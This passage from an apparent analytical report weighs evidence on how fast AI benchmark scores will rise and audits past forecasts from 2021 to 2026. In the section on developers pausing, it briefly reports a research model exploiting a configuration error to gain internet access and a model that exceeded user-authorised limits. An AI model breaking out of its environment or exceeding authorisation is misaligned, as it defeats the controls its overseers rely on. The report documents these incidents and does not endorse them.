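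The comparison is imperfect, as Naam says, because the two sets of tasks differ, but it shows that a high benchmark score can overstate how much a system contributes to the next system. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that reaches only the low branches works quickly until it has cleared them, so its early speed is a poor guide to the rest of the harvest. METR had six AI models start from a highly optimised record in the NanoGPT contest, with up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small improvements.

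More direct evidence came on 5 November 2026, when METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The factor was 1.9 on Anthropic's own version of the capability index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would imply that the pace without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

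If METR is right, AI help more than offset diminishing returns at one company for a year. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts by saying that the details could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

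The public record shows less acceleration. The best value on Epoch AI's index rose by 14 to 15 points a year through June 2026, much as before. METR's data included models that Anthropic hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Most benchmark questions are about the best published score, so their forecasters should give the public trend more weight, while allowing for a jump when companies release models they have held back.

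Rising costs fit both accounts. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has sped up while each unit of it has required more research spending. The same happened in chips, where growing effort hid falling productivity. A high forecast could therefore prove wrong if spending stops growing.

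### Computing power, data, electricity and money

Ho and colleagues' formula, *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, shows what happens if training computation *F* grows more slowly. Suppose it has been growing fivefold a year and slows to twofold. The yearly gain in ability from computation falls from *k* ln 5 to *k* ln 2, and

ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.69 / 1.61 = 0.43.

The gain falls to about 43% of its earlier size. Computation still doubles every year, but less than half the benefit remains.

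If algorithms keep improving, total progress slows by less than the part due to computation. Ho and colleagues put the whole trend at about 0.55 units of ability a year and attribute 0.3 of that to algorithms, which leaves 0.25 for computation. Cutting computation's part to 43% of its current value would reduce it to 0.11 and the total to 0.41, about three-quarters of the old pace. On the curve rebuilt earlier for FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, a model that scores 50% would then reach about 85% after a year instead of 90%.

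The effect could be larger, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, so slower growth in it may slow their discoveries too. If gains from algorithms shrink in the same proportion, the total drops to 0.24 units and the model reaches only about 73%. The effect of an input slowdown is uncertain mainly because it is unclear how far progress in algorithms depends on computing power. The history of AI provides little evidence on this, because the two have grown together for most of it.

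Rising costs make some slowdown almost inevitable. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and a dollar buys 40% more computation each year. If the computation used grows fivefold a year, the cost rises about 3.6-fold a year, to $46 billion after three years and about $580 billion after five. Few investors could pay for the run in the fifth year, and there might not be enough power stations to supply it. Cunningham and colleagues name electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits.

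So far, revenue has helped to delay the limit. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Revenue can't grow eightfold a year for long, but it was still growing when many forecasters expected it to run short.

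Data may run out too, because developers have already used much of the good text on the web. Cunningham and colleagues cite several researchers who expect a shortage of high-quality data to hold models back, but they also cite the counterargument that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. Naam points out that machines can generate unlimited practice problems in mathematics and programming, so the shortage is less serious there.

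Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues for a slowdown from 2027. Part of his case is that companies first used reinforcement learning on a small scale, so they could multiply the computation for it many times while barely changing the total bill. Once it takes up a large share of the training budget, another tenfold increase makes the whole budget several times as large. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 that matching the effect of a hundredfold increase in inference-time compute takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Increasing inference-time compute works better but adds to the cost of every answer.

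The falling cost of running models partly answers this. In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Costs have continued to fall for the most capable models. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on the Agents' Last Exam test at less than a third of the cost, less than three months after the older model's release. A company can use such savings to give each problem more computation for the same money. The savings don't remove Ord's concern about the training budget, and a slowdown that starts in 2027 would not be visible yet.

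METR looked for such limits inside Anthropic and, according to Infobae, found no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously slow progress in the next 12 months. It had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and had little confidence in this conclusion. In an earlier note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill said the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming. An input plateau looks unlikely within the next year or so, but the case for one by 2030 is much stronger, because costs that grow several-fold every year soon become unaffordable.

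### Whether the approach has a ceiling

Some sceptics think more effort won't help because the method itself is wrong. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposed an alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He thinks an intelligent system needs a model of how the world works, learned largely from observation, to predict the results of its actions and to plan. He thinks systems trained mainly to predict text lack such a model. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that develops world models.

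In talks from 2023 onward, LeCun added a mathematical argument. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. But reasoning models often recover by noticing a mistake and going back. They now solve hard problems with answers far longer than 10,000 tokens, so unrecoverable errors must be much rarer than one in a thousand tokens.

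This does not refute LeCun's main claim, which is about human-level intelligence. A language model could score 98% on FrontierMath and still be unable to plan a day's work in an unfamiliar kitchen. Naam, who expects AI to become superhuman in fields where machines can check answers, also notes that the best models need far more training data than people do, learn unreliably from continuing experience and fail at some things people find easy. These weaknesses matter for a benchmark that tests them, but they may not matter at all for a written exam with short answers.

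Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, made a claim closer to benchmark forecasting in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022). He argued that larger models were improving more at fluent language than at real comprehension, that the gains seen from size might not last, and that AI needed to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Minerva's jump on MATH came within months. Marcus had not forecast a score for MATH, and the unreliability he criticized was a real problem, but readers who took the title as a prediction about exam scores would have been badly wrong.

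In July 2025, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt forecast the progress that AI later made in mathematics. Todd reports that Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus can reply that a model that runs code or checks its proofs in Lean is partly the hybrid he recommended. That may vindicate some of his design ideas, but it doesn't support a low forecast, because companies were free to add those tools and did.

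### One S-curve after another

Growth that feeds on itself eventually meets a limit, and *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that the first half of the resulting S-curve looks just like exponential growth. Sceptics use this to argue against extrapolating fast growth. It can also be a mistake to assume that a curve that is levelling off will stay flat. Many people accept that every method has a ceiling and still expect scores to keep rising, because a new method can take over from an old one.

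Suppose scores from one method follow an S-curve that levels off at 40%, and scores from a later method follow one that levels off at 95%. The best published score in any year is the higher of the two.

| Year | First method | Second method | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 35% | 0% | 35% |
| 4 | 39% | 2% | 39% |
| 5 | 40% | 11% | 40% |
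| 6 | 40% | 48% | 48% |
| 7 | 40% | 84% | 84% |
| 8 | 40% | 93% | 93% |

In year 5, a forecaster who fits an S-curve to the best published scores finds a ceiling of 40%. The curve fits almost perfectly, but its forecast for year 8 is more than 50 points too low. The best published scores don't include the second method until it overtakes the first. Someone who had tracked that method separately would have seen its score rise from 2% to 11% while the best score stayed flat.

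A straight line fitted to the log-odds of the same six scores predicts about 95% for year 8, which is nearly right. But it was based on no more information about the second method than the S-curve was. If nobody had invented that method, the score would have stayed at 40% and the straight line would have been the bad forecast. Forecasters who extend a long trend line implicitly assume that new methods will keep arriving, while those who fit a ceiling assume that they won't.

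The reply from successive S-curves therefore depends on *r*, the chance that a new discovery closes the gap before the date. The transformer appeared in 2017 and the first reasoning model in 2024. If changes of that importance arrive at random once every seven years on average, the chance of at least one is about 25% within two years and 51% within five. These estimates are rough, because one interval is hardly enough to estimate a rate, and the much larger number of researchers today may shorten the wait. Smaller improvements, which arrive more often, may also be enough for a particular test. But Ott and colleagues saw hundreds of benchmark curves level off, which shows that a successor doesn't always come, or comes after people have stopped using the test.

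### The wall reports of 2024

The example resembles what happened in November 2024, when The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading AI companies were getting disappointing results from larger training runs. Many readers concluded that AI progress had stalled.

The reports were partly right. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, improved on GPT-4o by less than o1 had. It still gained 0.32 units of ability, which by Ho and colleagues' average would take about 6.7 times the training computation. OpenAI did not disclose how much computation it used, so the gain may have been below the trend, but making models larger clearly still improved them.

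The forecast that benchmark scores would plateau was wrong. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) lists what happened in the first ten months or so.

| Benchmark | Around the start of 2025 | October 2025 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 5% | about 25% | 1.85 |
| FrontierMath | about 10% | about 25% | 1.10 |
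| GPQA Diamond | about 75% | 85% | 0.64 |

GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level. Bengio and colleagues add that these gains came largely without larger training runs. They conclude that other clever techniques probably remain to be found and that progress is more likely to continue than to plateau. The evidence for the first year is strong, but one successful new method is weak evidence that another will follow.

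Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) notes that talk of a slowdown occupied much of the year's debate about AI, even as the 50% time horizon of the best model that METR had tested rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes. The newsletter argues that users did not notice the improvement because earlier models already answered most people's everyday questions well enough, which in effect made those questions a saturated test.

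The method that kept the trend going was already public when the reports appeared, since OpenAI had released its preview of o1 two months earlier. A forecaster in November 2024 could have believed every fact in the reports and still given a high forecast for FrontierMath, on the grounds that reinforcement learning had only begun to scale. Forecasters won't always have a new method like this to point to. If the gains from reasoning models fade, they will need to ask whether any comparable method is already producing results, even poor ones.

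### When developers stop or wait

Published scores can also level off because companies stop training models or withhold them, even if ideas, computing power and methods are plentiful.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company cut off internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, although the company did not announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

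At 14 index points a year, 11 days of progress adds 0.4 points. On the rebuilt FrontierMath curve, that raises the score of a model near 50% by less than two percentage points, a difference that chance alone could produce in a single run.

Holding back a finished model can matter more. In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, nearly two months later. At the same pace, the index rises 2.3 points in two months, or about ten percentage points for a model scoring near 50%. The release decision alone could have made a forecast for the end of October wrong by that much, but it would not have affected a forecast for the end of the year.

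An agreement among companies would have a larger effect. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. By late November, companies were still discussing how to measure the pace. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI had published its models' past perplexity scores, which measure how badly they predict text, and proposed perplexity as a shared metric.

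If companies halved their pace for a year, a model at 50% on the rebuilt curve would reach about 77% instead of 91%, a bigger loss than slower growth in computation alone would cause. But the public evidence so far shows short interruptions and no such cut. METR collected its data on Anthropic's acceleration between 12 August and 29 October, while the company's chief executive was asking everyone to go slower.

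## Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022, and their results

Forecasts from before ChatGPT are now old enough to check. The best documented come from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started in 2021, and from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Steinhardt and the tournament's teams wrote down their reasons, so we can compare both their arguments and their numbers with the results.

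### Steinhardt's 2021 contest

Steinhardt's research group paid forecasters on Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, which the group had helped to create. The others were Something Something v2, which tests how well a system recognises actions in short videos, and the CIFAR-10 robustness test, which measures how often a system still classifies small photographs correctly after someone has altered them slightly to mislead it. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, which 60 to 70 participants shared over the four years.

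Participants gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could compare each result with a 90% interval, the range that should contain the result nine times out of ten.

| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result | Position in the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | far above it |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | above it |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | inside |
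| CIFAR-10 robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% | inside |

If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four tests independent, the chance of two or more results falling outside their intervals would have been about 5%.

Robustness was the only test on which progress fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving faster than safety. The result also shows the danger of forecasting from a reference class as broad as "AI benchmarks". Companies were investing heavily in larger language models, which raised scores on MATH and MMLU but did little to help image classifiers resist attacks. The shortfall was under four points, though, so it is only mild evidence for either conclusion.

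The forecasts for MATH seemed bold at the time. Forecasters expected the best score to rise from 6.9% to 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that even the top of his range might not have included 50%. Computer science students who tried the test had scored between 40% and 90%, according to Planned Obsolescence, and at least one person had told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond AI. Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022, close to the 52% forecast for 2025.

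The forecasters predicted nearly linear growth in log-odds, with yearly steps of 0.67, 0.60, 0.53 and 0.88. That shape was sensible, but the slope was far too gentle. Minerva gained 2.61 in the first year, almost as much as the 2.68 they had expected over all four. They could hardly have measured the slope, because the test was a few months old and its only record was 6.9%. A forecaster in that position has to estimate a rate from other tests or admit great uncertainty. The commenter who later suggested LAMBADA as a base rate thought that even a score of 80% had deserved more than a 5% chance, but conceded that this was easy to say afterwards.

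The size of the forecasting error also depended on when Google published Minerva's result, which was 30 June 2022, the day the first questions closed. Had it come out a day later, the official result for 2022 would have been 6.9%, and forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic, even though they had badly underestimated progress on the test. The error would still have been clear a year later, since the best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, against their original forecast of 21%. LLM Stats' *MATH Leaderboard* now lists OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, at 97.9%, though Vals AI, which also tests models on MATH, raises the possibility of contamination.

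### Poor forecasters or a real surprise

The contest had weaknesses that might explain the errors. The average payout was about $20 per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. Eli Lifland, who published his own predictions for the contest, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU interval would have included the result without this limit. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

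Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, using software that allowed any distribution. Minerva's 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Even with better pay and better software, the forecasters did not foresee the jump.

### Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023

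After the first results, Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour forecasting scores on both tests for June 2023. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) records how they reached their numbers, so readers can check whether a good forecast came from good reasons.

The MATH forecast combined three approaches, the first of which was to extrapolate the trend in scores. Scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month and at that rate would have reached 85% a year later. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early gain, so Steinhardt guessed that progress on MATH would be 60% as fast as before, which gave an estimate of 71%.

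The second was a list of known ways to improve Minerva. The most promising was a better way to choose among its answers. When the middle-sized Minerva wrote 256 solutions to each problem, at least one solution had the right answer and sound reasoning on at least 68% of the problems, but voting picked the right answer on only 43%. Steinhardt expected such improvements to add a total of 21 points if a large company tried, which again gave 71%.

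The third was the chance that nobody would try. Important language-model papers had been appearing about 1.7 times a year. If they arrive at random, the chance of a year with none is *e*^(−1.7), or 18%. The same calculation for mathematical work, at 1.1 papers a year, gives 33%. If the two were independent, the chance of a year with neither would be 6%. Steinhardt doubled this to 12%, because a year with few papers of one kind probably has few of the other, and because developers of a new general model might not test it on MATH.

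Steinhardt then raised his median for MATH to 73%, partly because forecasters on Metaculus expected 74%. His median for MMLU was 82%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the results were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th.

OpenAI set the MATH record by training a version of GPT-4 further on mathematics. The table compares the percentage-point gains Steinhardt expected with his later estimate of what each change contributed.

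| Source of improvement | Expected in July 2022 | Estimated contribution by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice among answers | 8, possibly 25 | 0 |
| More mathematical training text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 4 | 4 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| Larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More general training text | not considered | 2 |

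The right-hand column gives Steinhardt's own guesses about a model whose training OpenAI has mostly kept secret. It still shows that a forecast can be accurate even when several of its parts are wrong. Steinhardt had not considered that a new model might have less mathematical training than the old one. He had also been thinking of better prompts as the source of the gain in reasoning, but it probably came from training on worked solutions.

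The zero in the first row is due to the contest's rules. OpenAI did find a better way to choose among answers, which added about 10 points, but it was trained on data that the rules did not allow. If that method had counted, the result would have been near 80%, around the 70th percentile of Steinhardt's distribution instead of the 41st. When GPT-4 with a code interpreter reached 84.3% that August, readers of Steinhardt's review also argued over whether such a score should count, since the competitions behind MATH forbid calculators.

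### The 2022 tournament

The tournament's final forecasts closed four months after Minerva, so participants could learn from the first surprise. The Forecasting Research Institute has since calculated the probability that each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. The fourth was about the year an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

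| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On every question, experts gave the actual outcome at least twice the probability that superforecasters did. Some of the experts' forecasts were reasonable, since events with a probability of 25% should happen one time in four. The superforecasters' forecasts are harder to defend, and the Olympiad result badly surprised both groups.

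The superforecasters did poorly partly because they were using old information. In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, according to Steinhardt. Minerva had just scored 50.3%, so they were in effect about 95% sure that two years of research would add less than five points. That makes sense only if most of them had not heard of Minerva. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament but stayed below the experts.

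Some information was available only inside a few companies. One participant said in a comment on Steinhardt's review that they had not forecast the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Forecasters were therefore partly predicting when a company would announce work it had already done, as well as predicting future research.

The experts had an advantage in part of the tournament, but across all 38 questions with known results by mid-2025, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant.

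Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect enthusiasm for their field as well as knowledge of it. The climate results are also evidence against the idea that forecasters underestimate technological progress in general.

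### Simple rules against forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat either rule. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the group beat the no-change rule, but the group did not beat the trend rule.

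These results cover all 38 questions, including many about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Assuming no change is hard to beat on those questions, but it is usually very inaccurate on a fast-moving AI benchmark. Steinhardt's figures allow a direct comparison on the two tests for June 2023, with errors shown in brackets, in points.

| Forecast made in summer 2022 | MATH | MMLU |
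|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% (−19.3) | 67.5% (−18.9) |
| Straight line in points | 85.1% (+15.5) | 81.9% (−4.5) |
| Hypermind median | 64.1% (−5.5) | 72.5% (−13.9) |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% (+3.4) | 82% (−4.4) |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The straight-line forecast and the Hypermind forecasters did about equally well, with average errors of 10.0 and 9.7 points. Steinhardt's average error was 3.9 points. He started from the same trend lines, then allowed for a slowdown and checked whether known methods could deliver the remaining gain. Two tests in one year are too few to establish that this approach is better, but in this case his judgement improved on the trend.

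Hypermind's MMLU forecast is the clearest error in the table, because its median for the following summer was lower than the score two published models could already reach in combination. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, and Minerva beat it by 20.1 points on the 19 scientific and mathematical subjects out of 57. Using Minerva for those subjects and Chinchilla for the rest would have added 20.1 × 19/57 = 6.7 points, for a total of 74.2%.

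### Which reasons held

People who gave high forecasts in the tournament could point to the earlier contest. Steinhardt quotes a participant who cited the gap between the 12.7% forecast and the 50.3% result on MATH as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". This argument relies on the track record of forecasters rather than of tests. It was good advice in 2022, but people who keep raising their forecasts after each surprise will at some point raise them too far.

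Results on MATH and MMLU also supported the argument from existing methods. GPT-4 set the MMLU record with a plain prompt containing five worked examples and no special training for the test. Steinhardt had predicted that general improvements to language models would matter most on MMLU, and he later concluded that most of the gain came from scale.

Sceptics were right that early gains are easier, at least on MATH. Scores rose by about 1.6 points a month in the year after Minerva, compared with 2.9 before, so progress was 55% as fast. Steinhardt had guessed 60%. Measured in log-odds, progress slowed more, to about 41% of its earlier pace. But the score still rose by 19 points that year, so expecting a slowdown didn't justify a low forecast. On MMLU, the official record rose faster than before, by 1.6 points a month compared with 1.2.

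Progress on these four tests did not require something better than deep learning, which some of the tournament's teams had said general AI would need. The systems that reached gold at the Olympiad were language models trained to reason at length. Even if such training counts as a new idea, it was developed in time for the 2025 Olympiad.

Forecasts of the resources used to build AI were too low by a wider margin. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* (2023), by Hadshar and the institute, converts the tournament's forecasts into yearly rates and compares them with Epoch AI's assumptions.

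| Yearly change | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.6 to 4.5 times |
| Spending on the largest training run | +6% to +11% | +6% to +20% | +34% to +91% |

Spending takes more than six years to double at 11% growth a year, and about 13 months at 91%. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million. Its own forecast was a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025. The world's stock of AI computing power has since grown about 3.3-fold a year, which is hard to reconcile with the tournament's rates. The tournament's rates for algorithms also look low compared with the later estimate of about threefold a year for language models, though the two may describe different kinds of system.

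These were errors about premise 4, what people would do with known methods. A forecaster who believed that larger models would keep getting better could still give a low forecast for MATH by assuming that nobody would pay for them.

### Whether four AI questions are four pieces of evidence

The tournament's four AI results all went against the superforecasters, and together they look like overwhelming evidence. If the four outcomes had been independent, the probability of all four occurring would be the product of their separate probabilities, which is about 0.2% on the experts' figures and 0.003% on the superforecasters'. The results would then favour the experts' view by a factor of 65.

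But the outcomes were far from independent. GPT-4 set the MMLU record in 2023 and was the basis of the MATH record that year, and a better general language model will tend to score higher on QuALITY too. If all four outcomes depended only on whether language models improved quickly, the joint probability could be as high as the smallest separate one, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The results would then favour the experts by a factor of only 3.7. The real factor probably lies between this and the one calculated by assuming independence.

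Statisticians have a rough formula for this. If *n* errors are equally large on average and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, then the average of all *n* is as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent errors. With *n* = 4 and a correlation of 0.5, the four questions are worth 1.6 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8 they are worth 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation here, but a figure near one or two seems more reasonable than four. Steinhardt's contest adds something, since Minerva surprised forecasters before the tournament's final forecasts and GPT-4 surprised them afterwards. It does not add two more independent tests, because it used MATH and MMLU again.

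The wider record is more mixed than the results on MATH and MMLU suggest. Open Philanthropy's review of Metaculus forecasts cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Personal forecasting retrospective* used that analysis to argue against drawing strong conclusions from the two tests. The commenter thought they were more relevant than an average AI question, but not by enough to outweigh the earlier finding.

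In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Planned Obsolescence reports that progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics, but faster in language, including programming. In the group's mid-2022 survey, researchers predicted that milestones such as writing a school history essay were years away, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached them within months. Because the forecasters of 2021 and 2022 mostly underestimated language models, their errors are a good reason to raise a forecast for another written exam, but a much weaker reason to raise one for a test of robots or of resistance to attack.

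## Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026, and their results so far

The errors of 2021 and 2022 were already public when people made the next round of forecasts, and some forecasters corrected for them. Respondents to a survey at the end of 2024 came close on most of its one-year questions. Forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which also predicts benchmark scores several years ahead, have again mostly been too low.

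### The survey of forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 421 people took part, and Epoch AI later compared their forecasts with the results. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. The 2022 tournament had a different group of participants, so more accurate forecasts in this survey don't prove that anyone learned from earlier mistakes.

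The survey covered five benchmarks. One of them, OSWorld, consists of everyday computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −13 |
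| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 |

Between 127 and 149 people also gave a valid 80% interval for each benchmark. On average across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these intervals contained the result, almost exactly the 80% expected of well-calibrated forecasters. In Steinhardt's contest, two of the four results had fallen outside a 90% interval.

The survey's overall median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was less impressive than it seems because it combined forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced o3's score of 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10 points above it.

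The faulty answer key also made the forecasts look more accurate. If errors capped the score at about 57%, a result of 40.7% would correspond to about 71% on a clean test. By that standard, even the forecasts from respondents who knew about o3 were about 20 points too low.

The same adjustment makes another forecast, which had seemed too high, look more accurate. In May 2025, Epoch AI's reviewer predicted that the FrontierMath score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and thought 75% was not unreasonable. The reviewer later attributed the apparent overestimate to reading too much into o3's jump and treating the benchmark's difficulty tiers as a guide to what AI could solve. But the best system would probably have scored close to 75% with a correct answer key, so the reviewer may have drawn the wrong lesson.

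Forecasters missed by a wide margin only on Cybench. Epoch AI guesses that some respondents failed to extrapolate from past scores and that many overestimated companies' reluctance to publish high ones. Extrapolation alone would not have helped much, since Pimpale and colleagues did it carefully and still forecast only 66%. Another cause is that the survey listed an outdated record of 35%. A US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, but AI Digest didn't know this at the time. The median respondent expected a gain of 1.11 in log-odds. The same gain from 45% would give 71%, so the outdated record may explain about nine of the 20 points by which the median forecast fell short.

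Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve, and others noted that companies work specifically on this test. Epoch AI thought both arguments were sound and was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty problems were the cause, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found faulty test cases in at least 16% of the problems, so a ceiling in the low or middle 80s is a good explanation for the lower scores.

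The other two results are approximate. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents were forecasting scores on a somewhat different test. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher.

### The expert panel on FrontierMath

In mid-2025, Murphy and colleagues asked the panel to forecast the highest score that any model would reach on Tiers 1–3 by the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. They told participants that the record was 19%, set by OpenAI's o4-mini in April. The range in the table runs from the median of the experts' 25th-percentile forecasts to the median of their 75th-percentile forecasts.

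| Deadline | Public median | Expert median | Expert range | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 27% | 31% | 23% to 41% | 40.7% |
| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 38% to 70% | 94% (September 2026) |
| End of 2030 | 50% | 75% | 52% to 93% | 94% (September 2026) |

The result for 2025 was almost ten points above the expert median, though just inside the range. The experts were further off with about half a year to go than the survey's respondents had been with a whole year. One reason may be that the panel saw a starting score of 19%, from Epoch AI, while many of the survey's respondents saw OpenAI's 24%.

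The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were already too low by September 2026. The forecasts were for the highest score reached, so later results can't lower it. A bell curve in log-odds, fitted to the experts' three figures for 2027, implies a chance of about one in 200 of a score of 94% or more.

Part of this surprise also came from the corrected answer key. A system that solves 94% of the sound problems would have scored about 54% on the old version. A straight line in log-odds between the experts' median forecasts for 2025 and 2027 gives 39% for September 2026, so their forecast would still have been about 15 points too low on the old version.

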